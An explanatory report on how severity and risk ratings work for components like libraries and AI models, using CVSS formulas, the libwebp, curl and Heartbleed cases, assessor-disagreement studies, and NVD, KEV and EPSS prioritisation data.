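# Rating the risk of general-purpose components whose harm depends on how they are used

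## Why one component can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another

An image-reading library turns an image file into pixels that a program can display or edit. Most programmers build an existing library into their program instead of writing their own. Suppose one such library has a flaw that makes it write outside the memory reserved for the picture when it reads a file with certain malformed data. An attacker who prepares the file carefully can use this to run commands on the computer. If a website uses the library to read pictures uploaded by anyone, a stranger may be able to take over its server. The same flaw does no harm in an offline photo tool that one person uses only on pictures from their own camera, because the tool never opens a file made by an attacker.

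The risk of published laboratory methods and AI models is hard to rate for the same reason. People build them into many different systems, and the harm depends on the system, but someone has to judge how dangerous they are before knowing which systems will use them.

Security researchers found a flaw of this kind in September 2023 in libwebp, a library for WebP images. Virtually every application that handles these images uses the library, according to Cloudflare's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability*. The developers of Imageflow, an image-processing server, warned in an advisory, GitLab's *GMS-2023-2725*, that the flaw affected anyone who ran the server on malicious files. They said people who processed only their own trusted files were probably safe but should still update.

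Organisations that scored the flaw without reference to any one system gave it different scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 8.8 and the Linux vendor Red Hat gave it 9.6, while CSA Singapore's *Critical Zero-day Vulnerability Affecting libwebp Library* (2023) put it at 10, under a second identifier. The scores of 8.8 and 9.6 differ in only one input, which is whether an attack can do damage beyond the vulnerable software. Red Hat justifies its higher score in *CVE-2023-4863* by guessing that customers may build their own programs with the library and run them on untrusted images.

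### Who does what, and what a rating measures

A component is anything that a component maker produces and releases for others to build into larger systems, such as a software library, a published method or an AI model. An integrator builds it into a larger system, and a deployer runs the finished system. For example, volunteers who maintain an image library are the component maker, a software firm that uses the library in a website package is the integrator, and a camera club that runs the package for its members is the deployer. One organisation is often both integrator and deployer.

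AI models are also components that others build into larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It describes integration as combining a model with other software, such as adding content filters and a user interface to make a chatbot.

Severity is how bad the consequences would be if a given harm occurred under stated assumptions. Risk combines severity with how likely the harm is and how many systems face it. Control of the whole machine would be a severe outcome in both the web server and the photo tool, but the risk in the photo tool is close to nil because nobody can bring it about there. People confuse severity with risk often enough that FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, added a reminder to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring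 System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the basic score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

A context-free rating describes only the component, so it is the same for every system that contains it, while a context-dependent assessment changes with the system, its users, its safeguards or its surroundings.

### Adding up the harm

The total risk from a component is a sum over the kinds of system that contain it:

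R = Σₖ nₖ × pₖ × hₖ

Here nₖ is the number of systems of kind k, pₖ is the probability that one of them suffers the harm in a given period, say a year, and hₖ is the size of the harm when it happens. If one web server in a hundred suffers a break-in each year, and a break-in costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per server a year. For the offline photo tool, p is zero, so a million copies add nothing to the total.

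A risk rating should count the harm that the component adds. The flawed library adds little if an attacker could already enter the server by another route. Bengio and colleagues call this added harm marginal risk, which they define for AI models as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

The sum remains correct when systems fail together, because expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent. But a thousand systems with unrelated flaws produce incidents fairly steadily, while a thousand with one shared flaw may produce none for years and then hundreds in a week. Bengio and colleagues cite this as a reason for concern about the small number of models that now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, since a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. An insurer or emergency team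 that has to handle hundreds of incidents in a week would need more information than R provides.

Component makers usually know none of the three quantities, including the number of systems. In *CVSS is dead to us* (daniel.haxx.se), the maintainer of curl, a free library for internet transfers, estimates that it runs in more than twenty billion installations, with a vast number of possible build combinations. This rough count of copies reveals little about how many are in each kind of system.

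The probability of harm depends on who can reach the component and whether they try to exploit it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* notes that vendors may not know how customers deploy their products, and compares equipment in a high-security government facility with the same equipment providing public wifi at a music festival. The score defined in FIRST's formal specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), excludes several measures of the size of the harm: the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life or property.

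AI developers are not much better placed. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers and regulators have difficulty following the full range of a model's applications because it is deployed across many sectors. A company that serves a model from its own computers can count its customers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, it can no longer count everyone who uses the model.

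### One component, three honest ratings

Suppose someone knew how a flaw in a library would affect each of the 1,000 systems that use it. The flaw would cause no loss in 950 systems, an expected loss of $10,000 each in 45, and an expected loss of $2 million each in the other five.

| Kind of system | Number | Expected loss each | Expected loss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw out of attackers' reach | 950 | $0 | $0 |
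| Some exposure | 45 | $10,000 | $450,000 |
| Heavy exposure | 5 | $2,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| All systems | 1,000 | $10,450 (mean) | $10,450,000 |

An assessor who looks at the typical system uses the median loss, which is zero, and calls the library harmless. Another uses the average, $10,450, and calls it a moderate problem, although no system in the table faces a loss of that size. A third uses the worst case, $2 million, and calls it grave. All three describe the library correctly. Their ratings differ so much because five systems, half of one percent, account for about 96% of the total loss.

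Even the $2 million is an expected value. It could represent a 10% chance of losing $20 million, so the actual loss could exceed the maximum in the table.

Adoption affects the measures differently. If the library spreads to another 1,000 systems with the same mix, the total doubles and the other measures stay the same. If it spreads to 1,000 more offline photo tools, the average halves and the total doesn't change.

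| Measure | 1,000 systems | 2,000 systems, same mix | 1,000 systems plus 1,000 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mean | $10,450 | $10,450 | $5,225 |
| Maximum | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $10.45 million | $20.9 million | $10.45 million |

A worst-case rating doesn't account for how widely a component is used, so a library gets the same rating whether it is in five dangerous systems or five thousand. An average rating can fall without anyone becoming safer.

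An assessor who lacks a full list cannot easily make up for it by sampling. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 systems would miss all five dangerous ones about 59% of the time, even if the assessor examined each sampled system perfectly. This is one reason to assume a reasonable worst case, the most harmful use that an assessor considers plausible, when the real use is unknown. FIRST recommends this for libraries. For an image converter, for example, it says the analyst should assume that programs accept pictures from untrusted sources over a network and pass them on without checking them.

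*On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) studied three million packages from Maven, a large collection of Java software. About a third of them depended, directly or through other packages, on something with a known vulnerability, but fewer than 1% had any chain of function calls that reached the vulnerable code. Checking dependencies alone would therefore flag about a million packages, of which fewer than 30,000 could reach the flaw.

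These figures count packages, many of which are themselves components, and don't include dollar losses. A path to the flawed code also doesn't mean a break-in is likely. The study supports the 950 zeros in the example much better than the five large losses.

In the small remainder of cases, a program can reach the vulnerable code, and this can be hard to see. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) reports 39 Python packages that carry their own copy of a vulnerable library and can reach the vulnerable function in it. The researchers confirmed each case with a short program that reached the function using only the package's public features.

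### Rating too high and rating too low

If a component's risk is rated too high, people waste effort, learn to ignore alarms and may lose something useful. If it is rated too low, they face a harm that nobody prepared for. How serious each error is depends on how burdensome the response to the rating is.

If a repair costs $1,000 for each of the 1,000 systems and every deployer makes it because of an alarming rating, they spend $1 million and prevent $10.45 million in expected losses. The 950 deployers who were never in danger waste $950,000 of that, but the blanket alarm is still worthwhile. If the repair instead costs $20,000, because it means taking a hospital's or a factory's systems out of service, repairing everything costs $20 million, nearly twice the loss it prevents. Repairing only the five exposed systems costs $100,000 and prevents $10 million. A rating that errs on the high side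 therefore does little damage when repairs are cheap, but when they are expensive, somebody has to find out which systems are exposed.

At the end of 2024, the curl project's security team rated a flaw as low severity because an attack needed an unusual set of circumstances. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then gave it a CVSS score of 9.1, which counts as critical, and news sites reported the score. The curl maintainer asked the agency to lower it to 5.3. Within ninety minutes the agency had changed it to 3.4, without explanation.

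The post on daniel.haxx.se describes how such mistakes burden users and maintainers, but not the agency that chose the score. Automatic scanners look up the name and version of each product on a computer and raise an alert when they find a score above some threshold. Worried users write to the project. Some have deleted parts of their operating system to silence a scanner, and others have contracts that oblige them to deal with every alert within a fixed number of days. The maintainer is an interested party, and one reader of the post reasonably asked why the curl team, which has no control over how people use its software, should trust its own guesses. The team knows the code far better than CISA does, but its "low" rating also ignores context, since it relies on the usual case as CISA's relied on the worst.

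The flaw in the libwebp library illustrates the opposite error. Apple's security team and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported it to Google on 6 September 2023. Five days later, Google issued an update for its Chrome browser, called the flaw critical and acknowledged that an exploit was already in circulation. The flaw's CVE, its public vulnerability record, described a problem in Chrome, but Firefox, Signal and the password manager 1Password also contained the library. On 21 September, Solar Designer (2023) complained to a security mailing list in *CVE-2023-4863* that the record still named only Chrome.

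Apple had meanwhile filed a separate record for its own image software. Schneier on Security's *Critical Vulnerability in libwebp Library* (2023) reports that researchers at the security firm Rezilion thought that the two records very probably described the same bug, and that "millions of different applications" would stay vulnerable as a result.

The mistake here was in n, the number and kinds of system that contained the flaw; nobody had underestimated its severity. A deployer who searched the record for Signal or 1Password would have found no reason to act. An error like this harms both deployers and the people whose messages and passwords they hold. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them.

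Lost benefits are harder to see than break-ins, and they matter more outside software repair. A patient whose hospital turns down a useful AI model because of an exaggerated rating will probably never know. Bengio and colleagues describe a resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

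### What people use the ratings for

Ratings help people decide what to fix, fund, release or restrict. Three traditions have developed around these decisions. Software-security teams score individual flaws, most often with CVSS, to decide which to repair first. Funders, universities and journals review dual-use research (legitimate work whose results others could use to cause harm) to decide whether it should go ahead and how much to publish. AI developers, and more recently lawmakers, sort foundation models into risk tiers that determine what safeguards a model needs and whether its developer may release it.

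These decisions differ in how easily people can reverse them. CISA corrected its curl score in an afternoon, though some websites kept repeating the old one. But a journal cannot recall a method that its readers have learned, and a developer cannot recall model weights that strangers have copied. In those cases the rating has to be good enough on the day of release, when people know the least about how the component will be used.

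## Scoring a software flaw without knowing where it runs

An assessor scores a flaw with CVSS by answering a fixed set of questions about how an attack would work and what it would damage. For a flaw in a library, many of the answers depend on the program using the library, and the assessor usually doesn't know what that program is. The scores for the libwebp and curl flaws come from CVSS version 3.1, which FIRST released in 2019. Version 4.0 followed in 2023.

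### The eight questions and the formula

The score most people see is the base score, which describes the flaw itself and is meant to be the same for every user. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the score's eight inputs, called base metrics.

Four of the metrics cover how easy the attack is. Attack vector (AV) records where the attacker has to be: anywhere on a network, on a neighbouring part of the same network, on the machine itself, or physically in front of it. Attack complexity (AC) is low if the attack works at will and high if it needs preparation or special knowledge. Privileges required (PR) records what kind of account the attacker must already have. User interaction (UI) records whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file.

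Three others rate the loss of confidentiality (C) when the attacker reads secrets, of integrity (I) when the attacker alters data, and of availability (A) when the service stops working. The eighth, scope (S), records whether the attack can do damage outside the security boundary of the vulnerable software.

Each answer has a numerical weight.

| Metric | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
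| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if scope changes) |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (each) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Scope | No weight; the answer selects the formula |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the National Vulnerability Database. When scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

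Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × combined loss

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to the next tenth, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, so is the score, however easy the attack.

Security teams abbreviate the eight answers into a string called a vector. The US database's vector for the libwebp flaw begins with AV:N, for an attack over a network, and AC:L, for low complexity, which means the attacker can attack at will. According to the rest of the vector, the attacker needs no account but needs a victim to do something, such as open a web page. The damage stays inside the software's security boundary, where the attacker can read everything, change everything and shut everything down.

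Combined loss = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

For a program that reads only local files, the attack vector changes from network to local and its weight from 0.85 to 0.55. Exploitability falls to 1.83, and the sum of 7.71 rounds up to 7.8. Both scores belong to the "high" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. (Scores up to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and those from 9.0 critical.)

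The offline photo tool that opens only its owner's pictures would also score 7.8. None of the eight questions covers whether an attacker can get a file into the program, so a flaw can be rated high severity even on a system where it poses almost no risk.

If scope changes, the formula is less tidy:

Impact = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵

The formula then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before rounding. With these rules, it reproduces every score that organisations gave the libwebp flaw.

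| What the assessor assumes | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program reads only local files | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 |
| A victim opens a malicious web page | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| A victim opens the page and the damage spreads beyond the software | 6.05 | 2.84 | 9.6 |
| The attack needs no victim and the damage spreads | 6.05 | 3.89 | 10.0 |

### Where the numbers come from

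The official specification doesn't explain the constants, the weights or the fifteenth power, but Mell and colleagues describe how they came about. In 2014 and 2015, members of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS took a set of real flaws, wrote a vector for each and gave it one of five severity labels. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that put each vector in the right range. No equation did this perfectly, so the specification allows a deviation of half a point. The labelled flaws covered only a small part of the 2,592 possible vectors, and the equation determines the scores for the rest.

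Mell and colleagues tested how well the equation matches its maintainers' views. They chose the 66 vectors that account for 90% of the flaws in the US database. Twelve members of the maintaining group compared these in pairs, judging which was more severe and whether the gap was large. The researchers merged the answers by a voting procedure, then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that agreed with the merged answers. The official scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

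The equation therefore summarizes its maintainers' opinions well. The test could not show whether flaws with higher scores cause more harm, because the experts compared vectors rather than losses.

Version 4.0 drops the equation. Its designers sorted the possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them from least to most severe. A vector's score comes from its group's rank, with a small adjustment for its position within the group. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for this version, the calculation also assumes the most severe values for the threat from attackers and for the user's surroundings until somebody supplies better ones. An unadjusted score therefore includes a worst case even if the assessor did not choose it.

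### The rule for libraries

In its user guide to CVSS version 3.1, FIRST (2019) tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case when they score a library apart from any program that uses it. For an image converter, that means scoring the attack vector as network. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, the analyst should assume high privileges, because they make the damage greater.

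The word "reasonable" limits what an analyst may assume. The analyst may assume an unusual configuration if the attack needs one, but not one that deliberately leaves the system open, for example because someone has switched off its security features or used a setting the vendor explicitly warns never to use. The analyst should also assume that the attacker knows the target well, including its usual defences.

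The analyst should then explain the assumption in the summary of the flaw. Anyone who scores a particular product containing the library has to recalculate the score. If the product opens only local files, the attack vector becomes local. If it never calls the faulty function, the flaw has no effect on it and the score is 0.

Under this rule, a single library flaw can properly score 8.8, 7.8 and 0 in three products. The method depends on integrators doing the second calculation, which requires knowing how their program uses the library. The person who made the first calculation usually cannot do it for them.

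### How the assumption gets lost

The rule puts the assumption in ordinary text, separate from the machine-readable score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too, but the vector has no field for assumptions. "AV:N" looks the same whether the analyst saw a program accept files from the internet or only assumed that some program would.

Many people and programs that use scores look only at the number. A developer of vulnerability-scanning software, commenting on the post at daniel.haxx.se, called the CVSS score a terrible measure of severity but said it was very often the only information a program could reliably extract from a CVE record. The developer had looked for a way to use the curl project's own ratings, which appear in the project's machine-readable files, but found that they were missing from the record by the time it reached the central CVE database.

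Contracts and industry rules also depend on the score. FIRST's guide gives the example of the payment-card industry's security standard, which requires shops that process cards to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Lowering the libwebp score from 8.8 to 7.8 would make no difference to such a shop, but lowering it to 0 would.

The guide also favours the higher score when a flaw's base score differs between versions or operating systems. A publisher may list every score, but if they give only one, it must be the highest. This protects users of the most exposed version, but everyone else receives a score calculated for a system they don't have.

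### A password leak in curl

CVE-2024-11053, the curl flaw that CISA scored at 9.1, could leak one site's password to another. Curl can read users' logins from a file named .netrc and, if told to, follow redirects from one site to another. When affected versions did both, they could send the first site's password to the second, but only if the file also had an entry for the second site with no password. The project's security team rated the flaw low because this combination is rare.

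CISA scored the flaw because the curl project had not. The project issues its own CVE records but leaves out CVSS scores because its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, considers them misleading. The CVE system lets approved organisations such as CISA add missing information to other issuers' records. According to heise online's *CVEs*, CISA may add a score only if the issuer gave none and there is enough information to work one out.

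CISA's 9.1 is hard to defend even as a worst case. In version 3.1, a flaw that only exposes information cannot score above 8.6, even if the attack is easy and the damage spreads to other systems, so CISA must also have entered some loss of integrity or availability. FIRST's guide tells analysts to count only the damage they are confident an attacker can do, even though an attacker who has a password might well use it to alter data. In the guide's example, a web server gives the administrator's password to anyone who requests it. The guide scores this at 7.5 because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a place to log in.

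Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that his counter-proposal of 5.3 was a score he could get the calculator to produce, so it didn't come from a careful reading of the rules either. With CISA's final score of 3.4, the flaw had been rated critical, medium and low, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

The curl team has considered entering its own scores to keep CISA from adding any. One reader suggested converting curl's four severity levels to fixed numbers, such as 2 for low and 5 for medium. The team decided against it because a published score needs a complete vector, and inventing answers to fit a preset number would be close to lying. According to Stenberg, the Go programming language's security team also leaves out scores and has the same problem.

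### A library recorded as a browser

Google's first record of the flaw in the libwebp library named Chrome as the affected product, so scanners searched for Chrome. The Record's *Vulnerability in popular ‘libwebp’ code more widespread than expected* reports that researchers at Rezilion found the library in the latest versions of several popular container images, which are ready-made packages of software for servers. Users had downloaded and deployed these images, including ones for WordPress, Python and the web server Nginx, billions of times in total. Yotam Perkal, Rezilion's head of research, thought Google had probably made an honest mistake by assuming that the flaw mattered only in Chrome.

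About two weeks after the first record, Google issued a second, CVE-2023-5129, which named libwebp as the product and had a score of 10.0. The Linux vendor SUSE shows the vector behind this score next to its own, which gives 8.8. The two vectors differ in two answers: the 10.0 score is based on the assumptions that the attack needs no action by a victim and that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable software.

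The first of these assumptions suits a library better than a browser. Someone has to visit a malicious page before Chrome loads the picture on it, but a server that automatically resizes uploaded pictures will process a malicious one without any action by a victim. Under FIRST's rule for libraries, an assessor could reasonably base the score on the server. That change alone would raise the score from 8.8 to 9.8. The case for changed scope is weaker because it depends on what the program around the library can reach.

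The issuer of the second record had rejected it as a duplicate of the first by 28 September, according to Salvatore's (2023) post to a security mailing list. The first record, which the vulnerability database osv.dev reproduces, now names both Chrome and libwebp. But it still describes an attack through a malicious web page, and it still has the browser's score of 8.8.

SUSE's page for the rejected record still shows the 10.0 score. Red Hat warns on its *CVE-2023-5129* page that scores for open-source components depend on vendor-specific factors, such as the version and how the vendor built it, so its scores may differ from those in the US database. FIRST's rule should work this way, with each integrator scoring its own product. A deployer who sees several scores still has to find out which, if any, describes their system.

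### Heartbleed and the value of what leaks

Scores can also be too low. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted traffic for a large share of websites. OpenSSL replied to a "heartbeat" message by sending its contents back. An attacker could send a few bytes and claim to have sent up to 64 kilobytes, and OpenSSL would fill the gap with whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked. That memory might contain users' passwords or the site's private key, which would let the attacker impersonate the site.

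The flaw, CVE-2014-0160, became known as Heartbleed, and site owners around the world had to repair their servers and replace their keys. The National Vulnerability Database gave it a score of 5.0 under version 2 of CVSS, in the middle of the medium band.

The score was low because of how version 2 measured a loss of confidentiality. An assessor could rate the loss as none, partial or complete, where complete meant that the attacker could read all of the system's data. Heartbleed attackers got pieces of memory and could not choose which, so the correct rating was partial. With that rating, the version 2 formula gives Heartbleed a score of 5.0. A complete loss would have given 7.8.

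The question covered how much the attacker could read and how much control they had over it, but the danger came from what the memory contained. A few kilobytes from a test server may be worthless, while the same amount from a bank may include the key that protects every customer's connection. Version 3 tried to fix this by letting assessors choose "high" when the attacker obtains only some information but its loss does direct, serious harm. With "high" selected, Heartbleed scores 7.5, the same as the leaked administrator's password in FIRST's example.

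Even Heartbleed's score of 7.5 doesn't account for how many websites used OpenSSL. CISA first scored the curl flaw 9.1, well above either score for Heartbleed, although both flaws leak secrets and the curl flaw requires an unusual entry in a user's password file. Heartbleed's score of 5.0 would still have exceeded the payment-card rule's limit of 4.0, but a company that repaired only flaws scored high or critical would not have fixed it.

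### Whether assessors agree

The three cases are famous because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often scores are unreliable. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, examined this with people who use CVSS at work. They first interviewed three experts and surveyed eighteen more to find out which flaws and metrics cause disagreement. In the main survey, in the winter of 2020–21, 196 users with an average of 6.5 years of CVSS experience each scored four flaws using version 3.1.

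Two of the flaws, one in Chrome and one in Adobe's PDF reader, Acrobat, closely resembled the one in libwebp. In each, a malformed picture inside a PDF file made the program write outside the memory reserved for it. FIRST publishes a model answer for both. Chrome itself receives the file from the internet, so the attack vector is network and the score is 8.8. Acrobat opens a file that another program has already saved to the disk, so the vector is local and the score is 7.8, even if the file arrived by email.

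About 30% of the participants chose local for Chrome, and about 40% chose network for Acrobat. One participant wondered whether to count the Chrome attack as network because the file arrived over the network, or as local because Chrome opens no network port for the attacker to use. Participants agreed even less about scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined scope, about 60% answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed". Agreement was close to what chance would produce, and one participant compared people's opinions to coin tosses.

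Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two that were new to them, and 68% put an original flaw in a different severity band.

| Flaw | People retested | Same band | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script stored on a website | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat picture flaw | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
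| Missing protection on a login cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, with 24 going down and 27 going up. If people had become stricter or had learned from experience, most of the changes should have gone the same way, so the near balance looks more like noise.

Participants with more CVSS experience were no more accurate, and neither were those who rated their own knowledge of the documentation highly. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it. The typical assessment took five minutes. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score for a weakness that seemed unimportant.

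Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and metrics that experts had already called troublesome, so their figures probably overstate disagreement about the average flaw. Their participants were also volunteers working from short descriptions, whereas an analyst at a software company may know the code and have colleagues who review the score. But the flaws were of common types, including the top three on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. They also cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which participants used version 2 to score flaws selected mostly at random, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the US database's.

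In the study, 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Almost half agreed with the stronger statement that there was *too much* inconsistency. In their comments, some valued CVSS as a common language for telling customers how serious a flaw is, or as rough guidance on what to repair first, and one liked the questions but disliked the score.

### One score for every user

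Wunder and colleagues measured disagreement between people looking at the same description. Stenberg's objection would apply even if every assessor agreed. He argues on daniel.haxx.se that a single number cannot describe a flaw in a library that runs in countless environments. The calculator also doesn't let him record that a flaw affects only a few users or an unusual platform. He would prefer every user or distributor to set scores, perhaps several, for their own uses. He doesn't expect version 4.0 to help, because it still produces one number.

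Several readers replied that he was criticising a misuse of the system. One wrote that a base score is an input to an organisation's own assessment, not a final verdict, and that rejecting it is like throwing out a thermometer because it doesn't cure the fever. Another pointed out that CVSS has always had additional metrics for adjusting the score to the user's environment, and that companies with trained staff know they are supposed to use them.

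Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides want the deployer or integrator to make the final assessment, and FIRST's rule for libraries requires this. They disagree about whether a provisional score does more good than harm when it may never be adjusted. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 70% of users wanted to adapt base scores with at least one of the optional scores, but only 55% used these at work. The participants were CVSS users who had volunteered for a long survey about it, so usage among all deployers may well be lower.

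The thermometer comparison also assumes that the instrument steadily measures something in the patient, but a library's base score partly measures a program the assessor has imagined. The score is most useful when the important answers are the same in nearly every program, as when a flaw can only crash the software and never exposes data. When the answers vary, as they do for libwebp, the questions are more useful than the total, because an integrator can check the vector for answers that are wrong for its own product.

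A reader who takes part in FIRST's CVSS group told Stenberg that the group was discussing how library maintainers could publish separate scores for different platforms. This would help with differences a maintainer knows about, such as operating systems, but the maintainer still would not know which programs pass strangers' files to the library. Stenberg answered that he did not know how to fix the problem and suspected nobody could.

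### The US database stops scoring everything

Until 2026, analysts at the National Vulnerability Database tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE, a process known as enrichment. They gave their own score even when the issuer of the record had already supplied one. NIST (2026) ended both practices on 15 April.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the three groups of flaws that NIST now prioritizes: those that CISA knows attackers have exploited, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical. The database still lists all other CVEs, but its analysts do not plan to enrich them. They have also set aside the backlog of unenriched records from before March 2026. If a record already has a score from its issuer, NIST no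 longer routinely adds a second one, though it may do so when the score doesn't seem to fit the flaw. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich or score a particular record.

The reason was the number of CVEs submitted each year, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were almost a third higher than a year earlier. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference on the day of the announcement.

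The number of new CVEs has since grown much faster than forecasters expected. FIRST had predicted about 50,000 for 2026, and an engineer at Cisco about 70,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

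Google's threat researchers reported 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, or about 350 a day (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). NIST enriched about 115 a day in 2025, its record year.

The number of serious flaws has also risen. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 flaws scored high or critical from a group of notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model. A company that fixes every flaw above a set score therefore has far more to fix than it did a year earlier, even if its own systems are no more exposed.

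NIST hopes to catch up through automation, and in August it asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA has published a separate plan for more accurate CVE records (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). Better records could prevent mistakes like listing the libwebp flaw as a Chrome flaw, but they cannot supply facts about each deployer's system.

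For now, more flaws will have only the score their issuer gave them, and the issuer is often the component maker. The maker knows the code best but may prefer its flaws to look minor. Deployers will see fewer conflicting scores, but they will also have a second opinion less often. Many records will also lack NIST's list of affected products, the information that was missing when scanners overlooked libwebp. The libwebp flaw would still qualify for enrichment, because attackers were already using it. A similar flaw in an equally common library, found before anyone exploited it, would qualify only if the federal government used the library or the library counted as critical software.

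## Adding the deployer's circumstances to a software severity score

A CVSS base score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and where the affected software runs, and a deployer needs to know both before deciding what to repair. One organisation can track the attacks and publish its findings for all deployers, but where the software runs varies by deployer, and often only the deployer knows it.

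### What attackers are doing

CISA keeps a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that it knows attackers have used. The list dates from November 2021, when CISA's *BOD 22-01* ordered US federal agencies to repair every flaw on it by a deadline. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, such as a patch. The libwebp flaw met these conditions within days of Google's announcement.

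A flaw's listing in the catalogue is a strong reason to act, but few flaws are listed. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 listed flaws, less than 0.5% of all published CVEs. A flaw may be missing because nobody has attacked it or because CISA hasn't yet confirmed an attack.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) covers nearly every CVE. Each day FIRST publishes a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metric values, mentions of it online and any published attack code.

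EPSS's developers judge a repair rule by three measures. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects for repair. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited within the next 30 days. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security in March 2025, has the developers' latest comparison of EPSS with CVSS on these measures. The company's *Performance* has newer figures, from January to May 2026, but only for CVSS.

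| Rule | Data | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair everything with CVSS 7.0 or more | 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Repair the highest EPSS scores | 2025 | 6% | about the same | 47% |
| Repair everything with CVSS 7.0 or more | 2026 | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| Repair everything with CVSS 9.0 or more | 2026 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

About 239,000 flaws had CVSS scores in 2025. A deployer who had all of these flaws and followed the CVSS rule would have repaired roughly 121,000, of which 114,000 were not attacked in the following month. Under the EPSS rule, the deployer would have repaired about 14,000, of which fewer than 8,000 were not attacked in that month, and would have stopped about as many attacks.

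Version 5 of the model followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares versions 4 and 5 on how well they rank exploited flaws above the others, using a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633.

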